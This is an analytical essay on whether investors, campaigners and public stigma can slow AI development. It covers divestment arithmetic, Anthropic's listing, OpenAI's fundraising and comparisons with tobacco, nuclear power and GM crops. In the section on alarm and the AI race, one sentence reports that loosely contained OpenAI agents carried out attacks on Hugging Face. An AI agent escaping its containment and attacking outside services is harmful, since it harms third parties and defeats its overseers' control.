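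Some tobacco screens deal with mixed businesses by setting a limit on tobacco's share of revenue, often 5%. Investors can't easily do the same for AI because, according to SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*, the biggest technology companies have not disclosed their revenue from AI products. The group, which works with union pension funds, filed shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in November 2026. It wants each company to report its AI revenue and the revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on its spending.

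Although the proposals are about wasted money rather than morality, they could affect how fast the companies build. A board that had to publish a large gap between the two figures would find it harder to defend another year of record spending. An ethical fund could also use the figures to apply a revenue limit.

Other fund managers prefer to choose among AI companies. Parnassus Investments, an American firm, looks for boards that oversee AI, take its risks seriously and respect shareholders' concerns. One of its managers cites Microsoft's audits of its own environmental footprint as a reason to invest. This approach lets a fund keep nearly all of its technology shares.

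### Asking for better governance

In October 2026 a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion said it expects companies that develop or use AI to publish principles and policies, have their boards oversee AI, show that they follow the policies, and assess AI's effects. Caldecott calls the statement important but notes that it avoids the questions on which investors disagree, such as who should bear the cost when AI replaces workers. A company could do everything the coalition asks and still develop AI as fast as before.

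Earlier requests of this kind had modest results. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) describes a coalition of 64 investors with $11.3 trillion that presses technology companies on ethical AI. Between 2022 and 2024, 19 of the 44 companies the coalition targeted published AI principles. Among all the companies the Alliance rates, the number with published principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 52 in September 2023 and 71 a year later, according to PRI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so many companies would probably have written something about AI without being asked. The coalition decided that principles were not enough and now asks how companies put them into practice.

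Investors can also vote on shareholder resolutions. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* examines 15 resolutions on AI at American companies between mid-2023 and March 2025. Support averaged 30% among independent shareholders, almost double the figure for environmental and social resolutions in general. Eleven of the 15 were about board oversight of AI or reports on risks to society, so even majority support would not have directly slowed AI.

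On average, 15 European fund managers backed 77% of the resolutions they voted on, while 20 American ones backed 30%. BlackRock supported one of the 15 resolutions, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. These three firms run many of the world's largest index funds, so a resolution they oppose has little chance of passing. The four most popular resolutions were at Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold shares with extra votes and can defeat proposals that most other shareholders want.

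### Silicon Boundaries

Ben Caldecott, who co-wrote the 2013 Oxford report on fossil fuel divestment, now helps run Silicon Boundaries, a joint venture with Theia Finance Labs that asks investors what they think about AI. The project is trying to identify thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. Training people or regulating AI well can raise the amount of AI that society can absorb. If companies build for more AI use than society can absorb, either society suffers or some of the investment is wasted.

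The project describes four possible futures, based on whether AI harms society and whether AI investments lose value. Society and investors both do well in "Goldilocks" and both do badly in "Icarus". In "Gilded Cage", investors prosper but AI seriously harms society. In "Luddite", society avoids that harm but investors lose money, because regulation, public backlash and poor economics hold AI back.

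In October 2026 the project published fifteen questions on which reasonable investors might disagree. Five concern the most advanced AI, including whether progress should be slowed and whether developers should submit to independent audits. Others concern military work, the concentration of power and whether companies need creators' consent to train models on their work. An investor's answers place them near one or more of seven types. For instance, a "safety first" investor worries most about catastrophe and loss of control, while a "capital discipline" investor worries most about spending that far exceeds returns.

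Silicon Boundaries fits the 2013 report's argument that a campaign does most damage by changing what investors expect. An investor who comes to think "Luddite" is likely will pay less for AI shares, even if they like AI. But Silicon Boundaries is not a divestment campaign, and a "growth first" investor could use its questions to justify buying more AI shares. The questions are too new to have had a measurable effect, and an investor who believes progress should be slowed still has to find a way to slow it.

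### Anthropic as the responsible choice

Some ethical investors have invested in a frontier AI company because they approved of it. In 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million. Ellmen reports that they saw the company's mission as a break from an industry interested only in profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a social purpose. Its share price had risen about 50-fold by October 2026, which would make the foundations' stake worth around $375 million.

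The purchase shows how hard it would be to give AI a core stigma among these investors. People who consider cigarettes immoral do not usually look for the most responsible cigarette maker, but the foundations judged Anthropic on its own conduct and expected a better AI company to do some good.

Critics have tried to use that reputation against Anthropic. Before the company's stock market listing in November 2026, Greenpeace accused it of inviting ordinary investors to help wreck the climate, according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*. Anthropic had reportedly signed a $3.4 billion deal in September for gas-fired engines to power data centres. A Greenpeace strategist argued that a company with its reputation should set a better example. The complaint is about one company's choices, and Anthropic could answer it by buying cleaner power without slowing its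 AI development.

Anthropic told investors that its brand faced extra scrutiny over the company's effects on society and the environment. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that the company also warned that some investors might refuse to buy its shares if they found its ESG policies inadequate. Companies list even unlikely risks in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that many investors would refuse.

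The ethical investors who commented publicly mostly asked for information. Blaine Townsend of the American firm Bailard wanted a proper account of AI companies' energy use, water use and effects on already polluted neighbourhoods. ESG funds disclose their holdings only periodically, so it is too early to count how many bought the shares.

### Shares without control

Public shareholders have very little power to change Anthropic by voting. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, although they own only about 10% of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's mission, holds another special share that elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

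Voting therefore loses its theoretical advantage over selling shares. Even a unanimous vote by public shareholders for slower development would fail if the founders opposed it. The same structure also prevents impatient shareholders from forcing the company to drop a costly safety measure. Whether the structure slows or speeds up AI depends on what the founders and the trust want.

Stuart Riddick, a director of sustainable investment at the fund manager Aberdeen, accepts that there can be good reasons for such a structure. In *Anthropic Börsengang zeigt, warum Governance gerade bei KI-Unternehmen besonders wichtig ist*, he argues that investors with weak voting rights need more openness in return about how the company chooses directors, who interprets its mission and what happens if that interpretation proves wrong. SOC Investment Group went further and in October asked three of the banks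 selling the shares, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, to postpone the listing.

### What happened when the shares went on sale

The listing went ahead on 19 November 2026. An investor boycott could have done the most direct harm at that point, because nearly all the money went to the company itself.

Demand for shares in Anthropic's initial public offering was strong. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but about 980 million were sold at $83, including some 23 million from the founders, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Including extra shares sold by the banks, the offering raised $93.5 billion, the most of any in history. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested another $26 billion. These companies sell chips or computing power, so they have a commercial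 reason to fund an AI developer whatever ethical investors think.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. On 24 November they closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price, after falling as low as $75.61 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By 3 December they had reached a record close of $121.04, 46% above the offer price (*Anthropic Aktie*, 2026). Ethical objections to AI hardly changed over this period. The November fall coincided with a wider drop in technology shares, as investors worried about the cost of computing and rising interest rates.

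Index funds will also buy the shares automatically. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, under a new rule that admits very large companies after about 15 trading days instead of three months. An analyst at JPMorgan expects this to lead to more than $12 billion of purchases. Someone with €10,000 in a fund that tracks the index will then own about €100 of Anthropic unless they move their money. Many of Anthropic's new owners will therefore never have chosen to invest in it, whereas earlier campaigners had to persuade investors to sell investments they had chosen.

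### OpenAI's harder search for money

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not list that year. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*, though it had set no date by early December. It has also struggled to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had commitments for about $11 billion.

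Moral disapproval is unlikely to explain the resistance OpenAI has met in trying to raise $20 billion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic, and that investors doubted the two companies should have similar valuations. The campaign to cancel ChatGPT doesn't seem to have driven investors away either. Since it began, ChatGPT's weekly users have risen by about a third, to 1.2 billion, and paying users have roughly doubled, to nearly 100 million.

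The shortage of money seems to be changing what OpenAI works on. In early December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that most projects should aim for results within about six months, and managers wanted work that would soon earn revenue, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). If more expensive capital has this effect at other AI companies, they may cut long-term research first, which could delay more powerful models but also safety research.

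OpenAI is not short of capital either. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, so even the reduced price is almost 50% higher.

### The cost-of-capital sum for AI

In the earlier tobacco example, exclusion raised the cost of capital by about 0.012 percentage points. If the same investors, with 15.6% of all capital, avoided AI companies worth 20% of the market and nothing else changed, the extra required return would be

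3 × 0.20 × 0.0225 × 0.1848 = 0.0025

or about a quarter of a percentage point a year, 20 times as much as for tobacco.

The effect is larger for AI than for tobacco because the remaining investors have to take on much more risk. They would barely notice raising tobacco from 1% to 1.18% of their wealth, but they would have to raise AI from 20% to 23.7%. A bad year for AI would already hurt them badly, so they would want a substantial discount before buying more.

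For the same reason, excluding AI is expensive. Suppose AI shares return 30% in a year and all other shares return 10%. The whole market returns 14%, so a fund without AI falls 4 percentage points behind. A fund without tobacco would be only 0.2 points behind if tobacco did equally well. CalPERS lost roughly 0.05 points a year by excluding tobacco and still had to defend the decision repeatedly. A fund without AI could also finish 4 points ahead of the market in a year when AI shares did badly, but few pension trustees would want one ethical judgement to affect returns that much.

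The 15.6% figure is optimistic for AI because it is the share of managed money behind the tobacco pledge, and no comparable group has promised to avoid AI. If every member of the $11 trillion coalition sold its AI shares, the investors excluding AI would hold about 9.5% of managed money, and the cost of capital would rise by 0.14 percentage points.

Even a quarter-point rise in the cost of capital would stop few projects. A $1 billion data centre with an 8% cost of capital would have to earn $82.5 million a year instead of $80 million. By comparison, if local opponents delayed the opening by six months after the company had spent the money, the idle capital would cost it about $40 million.

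The result also depends heavily on how closely AI shares follow the rest of the market. If AI shares were as easy to replace as the dirty shares that Berk and van Binsbergen studied, the effect under their formula would be only 0.03 points. If the unshared volatility were 30% instead of 15%, the effect would be about one point, enough to make some companies reconsider their weaker projects.

### Lenders

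AI companies need new money far more than cigarette makers do. By September 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. That covers the $70 billion due within a year, but the company will have to fund most of the remaining commitments from revenue, new shares or loans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would like to borrow in future.

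The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a Reuters report in November on the Bank of England's warning about AI debt. Refusing to buy new bonds would affect these companies more directly than selling their shares. But companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet also earn large profits from older businesses, and investors all over the world buy their bonds, so they are unlikely to face anything like the shortage of specialist lenders that hurt coal companies. The Bank of England was concerned that AI might not earn enough to justify the debt, which is a financial objection rather than a moral one.

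Smaller or riskier borrowers would be easier to hurt. OpenAI plans to borrow, and its lack of a rating from the main credit agencies could raise its interest costs. A developer building one data centre for one customer may have few banks to choose from. However, a large American bank that publicly refused to lend to AI companies would risk an investigation under the 2025 executive order on debanking.

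Campaigners may have more influence over lenders by making projects riskier. In September 2026 Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events beyond a company's control, over a New Mexico data centre meant to supply OpenAI. Opposition from environmental groups and setbacks with regulators had complicated its search for electricity. A bank with no moral objection to AI could still charge more for similar loans.

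## How the industries compare, and the arguments over slowing AI

Investors have done little to slow AI companies, while local councils have stopped individual data centres. The older campaigns had equally uneven results. Most countries gave up landmines within a few years, but Bitcoin still runs on the same energy-intensive system that campaigners criticised in 2022.

Six conditions might explain why the campaigns' results differed. A campaign should be more likely to succeed if people can see the industry's victims, if its target is narrow, and if users can easily switch to something else. It also needs an owner it can shame. It should struggle if governments want the product, or if rivals abroad will carry on the work.

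### Six conditions

The table treats landmines and cluster munitions separately from other arms, because those campaigns went so differently.

| Condition | Tobacco | Mines and cluster munitions | Other arms | Cryptocurrency | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Many | Many | Many | Fraud victims, but few from energy use | Some, but few from frontier research |
| Narrow target | Cigarettes | Two kinds of weapon | No | Bitcoin mining, NFTs in games | Only single contracts or buildings |
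| Easy substitutes for users | Few before vaping | Yes, in peacetime | No | Yes, for most users | Other AI products, but little outside AI |
| State demand | Weak in most countries, strong in China | Weak in most countries until 2022 | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| An owner to shame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for Bitcoin itself | Yes, though founders often control the votes |
| Rivals abroad | Yes, but they matter little to health at home | Yes | Yes | Yes, and miners can move | Yes |
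| Result so far | US smoking down by almost three-quarters since 1980 | Most countries joined the mine ban, five have left | Investors left and many returned | Small firms gave way, Bitcoin did not | Some buildings stopped, frontier research continues |

Campaigners won most reliably when they asked an owner to give up something small. A video game studio cancelled its NFT auction within a day, and Northrop Grumman gave up a contract to test old cluster munitions. Managers at both companies could decide alone, and neither company depended on what it gave up. The same is true of Google's drone contract and Amazon's four data centres in Virginia. Such small concessions usually have little effect on the industry.

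Restrictions and divestments tended to be reversed when governments wanted the product. Congress lifted its arms embargo soon after war began in 1939, Russia's neighbours left the mine treaty, and many European funds went back to buying arms shares. AI is closer to ordinary arms than to cigarettes in this respect, since the Pentagon wants it and most governments hope it will grow their economies.

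But no government needed cryptocurrency, and American politicians embraced it anyway after the industry spent heavily on elections and won Donald Trump's support. Tobacco also doesn't fit the pattern, because smokers had few good substitutes for an addictive product and millions of them still quit. They had decades to do it, and taxes and smoking bans also encouraged them to quit.

Visible victims seem to matter less than campaigners hope. Mine casualties were rising when five countries left the mine ban treaty, and the survivors of Hiroshima haven't persuaded any of the major nuclear powers to disarm. NFTs in games had hardly any victims, yet players got several NFT projects dropped.

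How much foreign rivals matter depends on the harm a campaign is trying to prevent. An American who stops smoking is healthier even if China makes more cigarettes, but giving up landmines leaves Finland more exposed if Russia keeps its own. AI involves both kinds of harm. A town that refuses a data centre avoids its noise and water use however many China builds, but a country that slows frontier research because it fears losing control of AI gains much less if other countries press ahead.

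With six conditions and only a handful of industries, almost any result is easy to explain after the fact. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two technologies that did slow down, are a fairer test of the pattern.

### Nuclear power in the United States

About half of the nuclear reactors that American utilities ordered never opened. In *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries*, Piazza (2016) asks why some utilities abandoned their reactors while others finished them. Piazza and Fabrizio Perretti studied 214 reactors that utilities completed or cancelled between 1970 and 2000, excluding those that state governments or courts had stopped. To measure stigma, they classified about 5,700 *New York Times* articles on civilian nuclear power and calculated what share of the previous three years' coverage was negative.

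When that share rose by one standard deviation, a common yardstick for a sizeable but ordinary change, the odds of cancellation rose by about 13%, which would raise an even chance of cancellation to about 53%. If Piazza means percentage points, which the statistical method would normally produce, the chance would rise to 63%. Either way, most of the decision depended on other things. Snoeren's summary for general readers, *When Too Much Is Too Much*, describes utilities as "much more likely" to abandon nuclear power when stigma was intense, which overstates the effect if the lower figure is right.

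The effect was weaker when the newspaper was covering nuclear power heavily. Piazza and Perretti suggest that readers get used to bad news, so later criticism threatens a utility less once it has survived the first wave. Utilities with a larger share of nuclear plants were also less likely to cancel, even though they were presumably criticised the most.

This is some of the best evidence that stigma can stop construction, but it has a serious weakness. The share of negative articles was the same for every reactor in a given year, so anything else that changed from year to year could have produced the same result. Piazza and Perretti allowed for fuel prices and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but not for interest rates or slower growth in electricity demand, both of which hurt expensive plants that take many years to build. They could estimate costs for only 84 reactors, of which utilities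 had cancelled just ten, so they could not rule out that the cancelled reactors were more expensive.

Stigma also mainly affected reactors that had not yet been built. In the ten years after Three Mile Island, utilities completed 67 reactors and cancelled 39. Regulators approved no new ones between 1978 and 2000, but most working plants kept running. Companies may likewise finish the data centres they have started but find it harder to begin others.

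Piazza's dissertation also includes a finding, made with Dan Wang, that protests against a planned reactor were more likely to end in cancellation when they made fewer claims and used a wider range of tactics. Cancellation was less likely when other protests raised different complaints. These findings fit the history of landmines, where campaigners made a single demand.

Winning also seems to encourage protesters. Piazza and Perretti's *Firm behavior and the evolution of activism* (2020) found that antinuclear protest increased after a utility cancelled a reactor, even though the threat had receded. Platformer reported in 2026 that the number of organised groups opposing data centres had doubled to 833. Their wins may have attracted new members, but a rise in proposed data centres would have the same effect.

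### Modified crops in Europe

European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Activists had been warning about the crops since the 1980s, with little response from the public or politicians. Then the mad cow disease crisis of 1996 and the news in 1997 that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep made people suspicious of what scientists and companies were doing to food and animals, though neither event involved GM crops.

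The protesters against genetically modified (GM) food had powerful opponents. Monsanto, the largest company in the business, spent about $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe in 1998. But supermarkets sold the food, and shoppers could easily buy something else. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and other big European supermarkets followed within about a year. They lost very little, because GM food was hardly cheaper and tasted the same.

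National governments, several of which included green parties, could also block approvals. In June 1999 a group of countries said they would approve no more GM crops until the rules were stricter, and new approvals stopped for several years. By 2018 farmers in the European Union were growing about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Some activists raised the cost of research directly by destroying crops in test fields. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though the approval freeze would have discouraged trials anyway. Destroying crops is also a crime, which makes it a poor model for a campaign that depends on public sympathy.

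Nobody can say how much of the change came from the protests rather than mad cow disease. The protests probably mattered, because supermarkets would not have known from a food scare alone which ingredient to remove. But the protests did not stop the technology. American farmers kept planting GM crops, and Europe kept importing them as animal feed.

### What these two cases add

Neither nuclear power nor genetically modified crops had many visible victims. Nobody died in the accident at Three Mile Island, and nobody could point to anyone poisoned by modified maize. Fear of what might happen was enough to turn people against both, which should encourage those who worry mainly about AI's future harms.

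Both technologies had easy substitutes. Households noticed no difference between electricity from nuclear power and from coal, and shoppers could buy ordinary soya. Governments had promoted nuclear power, but they could supply enough electricity without new reactors. So these cases support two of the six conditions, substitutes and weak state demand, and count against the idea that a campaign needs visible victims.

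AI looks like a hard case on both counts, at least if a campaign attacks AI as a whole. But slowing the development of more powerful models would not take away anything people already have. Even if companies stopped training them, customers could keep using the present ones, much as Americans kept using the reactors that utilities had already built. The losers would be those counting on the next model, including investors who have paid for it and governments that expect to need it.

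### Miller's case for a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks moral condemnation could slow AI faster than regulation could. He made this argument in 2023 as a prediction about when human-level AI would arrive, and later turned it into a call to action.

Miller expects AI to take people's jobs, produce disturbing sexual material and help criminals commit violence, and thinks generations of films about hostile machines have prepared the public to react badly. Miller argues that people tend to treat serious harm as evil, and condemn whoever is behind it as well as the act. The condemnation then spreads to anyone who deals with the culprits, as it spread from a private prison company to a university that wanted to name a stadium after the company.

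Miller describes four ways this would slow research. Talented people would leave AI companies because their friends and families would be ashamed of them. Investors would sell, partly to protect their own reputations. Suppliers, including chip makers, banks and even landlords, would refuse to deal with the industry. Finally, politicians would find it much easier to pass strict laws, and ordinary people would help enforce them by reporting anyone who carried on in secret. Miller thinks global regulation is probably impossible unless people in many countries already think the work is wrong.

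This could in theory be faster than regulation because researchers can resign and suppliers can turn down orders without waiting for a treaty.

The first step of the argument looks stronger now than it did in 2023. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* collects polls from 2025 and 2026 that show distrust of AI and dislike of the people who build it. Some people now also object to AI on moral grounds. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) is by the lead researcher on a working paper about the moralisation of AI. Michael Inzlicht, who introduces the article, observes that people sometimes refuse to examine their strong opinions.

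The rest has mostly not happened. Frontier AI companies still attract staff and suppliers, and Anthropic had no trouble selling its shares. Only the law has begun to change, through local and state limits on data centres. Miller expected social pressure to develop faster than formal rules, but so far the opposite has happened.

Pornography fits the theory poorly, because it is disreputable almost everywhere and still makes a lot of money. Miller answers that a few people with a camera can make pornography, whereas frontier AI needs enormous sums of money, scarce chips and highly skilled staff, so more groups could hinder it by refusing to take part. This argument is reasonable for suppliers and staff but weaker for investors, since a company raising huge amounts needs only enough willing investors, and the earlier calculations suggest that a large minority could stay away without much effect.

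### Is AI too broad and useful to stigmatise?

AI is used for everything from cancer scans to spam, so a company that makes medical software can denounce fake pornography as loudly as anyone else. People also find it hard to condemn something they use every day, and many who dislike AI feel they can't do without it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) describes a 20-year-old student in North Carolina who feels obliged to learn AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicts with the student's ethics.

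Campaigners can reply that they don't need to condemn all AI. The landmine campaign left the rest of the arms trade alone, and opponents of GM crops didn't object to ordinary plant breeding. An AI campaign could similarly accept existing products and object only to building systems more capable than any human expert.

This is the best available answer, but the line is harder to draw for AI than for landmines. Anyone can tell whether a weapon explodes when a person steps on it. A new frontier model is both a research project and next year's office assistant, so campaigners would have to explain why a slightly better assistant is a moral outrage. They might do better with a measurable limit, such as the amount of computing power used in training, although few people would feel strongly about a numerical limit.

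### Would governments protect it anyway?

Governments that think AI will decide wars are unlikely to let public disgust stop them from developing it. The mine treaty shows how quickly a government can set disapproval aside when it feels threatened, and a country might fear falling behind in AI more than lacking mines.

Sweden is the best counterexample, and shows that public opinion can help change what a state wants for its security. It worked on nuclear weapons after the Second World War and had the ability to build them by the late 1950s, when many Swedes were in favour. Opinion then changed, protesters organised, and the governing Social Democrats risked splitting over the issue. Sweden formally gave up the programme in 1968.

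But Swedish leaders also had practical reasons. The weapons were expensive, and a small arsenal might have drawn Sweden into a war without deterring one. Campaigners against frontier AI would similarly need to argue that winning the race would leave a country less safe. Moral disapproval could then give politicians a reason to listen, but would probably not be enough by itself.

### Who gives way first?

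Shame works best on people with a conscience, so it may drive out the most careful developers and leave the work to others. When Google gave up its drone contract, Palantir took over much of the project. If 100 safety-minded researchers left a company and 80 joined a rival, the industry would lose only 20 people, but the company they left would have fewer people raising safety concerns.

The nuclear study points to a related problem. The least committed utilities were the most willing to cancel, and a large technology company with many other products might likewise reduce its frontier research before a company that does nothing else. Firms with no other business to fall back on would then do a growing share of the research.

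AI work could also move to countries where people are less worried about it. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 24,000 adults in 30 countries, in which people in almost every other country viewed AI more favourably than Americans did. The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky links American pessimism to what happens to Americans who lose their jobs. If he is right, a global backlash could not happen until workers elsewhere felt equally exposed.

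Supporters of stigmatising AI have two replies. Miller wants to condemn everyone who builds or funds advanced AI, including the safety staff of frontier AI companies, so moving to a more respectable rival would not spare anyone the stigma. Moving work elsewhere is also rarely easy or complete, as China's ban on Bitcoin mining showed.

Buildings should be harder to shift than people, because a researcher can change employers in a week and a data centre can't.

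### Does alarm feed the race?

Warnings that AI could be powerful enough to end civilisation may persuade people to try to build it first. Newport makes this argument about OpenAI and Anthropic, where many staff reportedly believe that humanity's fate depends on who wins the race to build it. Newport argues that this belief makes people care less about the damage they do. Newport's example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's experiments with loosely contained AI agents led to attacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

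Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction serves the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers. Cigarette executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and agreed to answer the evidence on smoking by asking for more research, whereas AI executives talk about enormous future dangers. Kayser-Bril argues that this talk distracts politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built.

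The evidence for this is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them did pause. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

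Executives may well have benefited from the warnings, but that doesn't show they invented them for that purpose, and Kayser-Bril thinks a secret agreement is unlikely. Not everyone in the industry welcomes alarm. OpenAI's Sam Altman has complained about "fear-based marketing", according to Axios. The profits at stake would give companies a reason to race even without any warnings of extinction.

Campaigners can reduce the risk by choosing their words carefully. Saying that AI will give its owner unlimited power encourages generals and investors to pursue it. They have less reason to hurry if campaigners say that nobody knows how to control the technology, including whoever builds it first.

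### Ng's complaint about the campaigners

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng (2026) accuses the "anti-AI coalition" of choosing its arguments for their power to frighten people. Ng, who teaches AI and invests in AI companies, cites a British group's study of messages meant to raise alarm. Warnings about extinction largely failed to persuade people. Warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng respects those who sincerely fear extinction but distrusts organisations that switch to whichever message tests best.

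Ng has found a real weakness, although testing messages does not make them false, and somebody can worry about both extinction and electricity bills. A campaigner who wants to stop frontier research but talks mainly about water will attract supporters who leave once the company installs a better cooling system. The nuclear protests that made fewer claims were more successful, so adding popular complaints could make a campaign larger but less effective.

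Ng also warns that a successful campaign can do harm. Ng argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear power held back new plants and led to millions of early deaths from the air pollution that other fuels caused. Ng blames oil companies for spreading the fear, while Piazza gives a larger role to local residents and environmental groups, beginning with opposition to a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1958. The point about pollution holds either way, because coal supplied much of the electricity that reactors would have produced. Slowing AI could likewise delay new medicines. Whether that delay would be justified depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, which can't be determined by studying stigma.

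Ng wants faster AI development and Kayser-Bril wants stricter regulation, but both think some AI companies exaggerate the dangers to get rules that suit them. Ng thinks big companies want to block free, openly shared models that compete with their own.

### Shaming individuals

In a later appeal, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, Miller asks critics to call AI developers evil and ostracise them. Developers who repent could regain acceptance by exposing what their employers had done. Miller argues that people will not believe a warning about extinction from someone who stays on friendly terms with those responsible.

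Several people who share Miller's fears objected in the discussion that followed. One argued that calling a person evil, rather than their work, closes off conversation and makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Miller replied that a decade of polite conversation had not slowed the companies down. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who is therefore one of the intended targets, doubted that the tactic would work. The researcher, who lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, also found the thread's discussion of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann abhorrent.

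One researcher's annoyance fits the research on arms executives, which suggests that outside condemnation can push people closer together. But it does not prove that shame fails, since people seldom admit that shame has affected them.

The more serious objection is that somebody may get hurt. In April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home and made threats at OpenAI's headquarters. Days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had approved a data centre, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*. B2B News (2026) reports that the Texan is charged with attempted murder and that prosecutors link the attack to hatred of AI. Altman responded by asking people to tone down their language.

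Miller has always called for peaceful methods and argues that violence would deprive the movement of its moral advantage. There is no evidence that Miller's writing influenced either attack, and nobody could criticise a powerful industry if one violent stranger could discredit all its critics. But when a campaign calls named people traitors to their species, a few of those who hear it might take it as permission for violence.

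The risk seems unnecessary, because the "truth" advertisements against tobacco worked without relying on hatred of individual employees. Campaigners can criticise a chief executive's public decisions without targeting junior researchers or publishing anyone's home address.

### Four different aims

People who talk about slowing AI may want to stop one use of it, delay construction, change one company or slow the development of the most advanced systems. Success at one of these goals is weak evidence of success at the others.

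Campaigners can sometimes stop a particular use of AI, at least at one company, as Google's staff did in 2018 with the analysis of drone footage. But the Pentagon kept using AI for this, so ending a use altogether would probably take a law or a treaty, as it did with landmines. Even then, the countries that most want the technology may refuse to join a treaty.

A campaign can also realistically change one company's behaviour, though the change may not last. OpenAI reworded its Pentagon contract but kept it, and Google later dropped its pledge on weapons. Both companies responded when employees as well as outsiders were complaining, so such a campaign depends on staff who are hard to replace and willing to protest.

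The evidence that public opposition can slow AI is strongest for data centre construction. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports a record number of data centre cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, amid local resistance. Entrepreneur puts the number at 20. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, whose job is to warn investors about risks but who have no obvious reason to flatter protesters, called public opposition an emerging "binding constraint", especially on data centres. In Missouri, voters removed half of a city council over a $6 billion project, which then did not go ahead. Some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway, and others will reappear elsewhere, so counting cancellations overstates the delay.

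There is no good evidence yet that public pressure has slowed frontier AI development. Blocking data centres could slow it in principle, because frontier models need a great deal of computing power. If a company's computing power would otherwise double every year and opponents permanently blocked a tenth of it, the company would reach each level about eight weeks late. To delay it by a year, they would have to block half.

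Research may be delayed by even less than eight weeks, because a company that runs short of computing power can give its customers slower service or raise its prices, and keep its best machines for training its next model. Opponents would then make AI slower or more expensive to use before they had much effect on its development.
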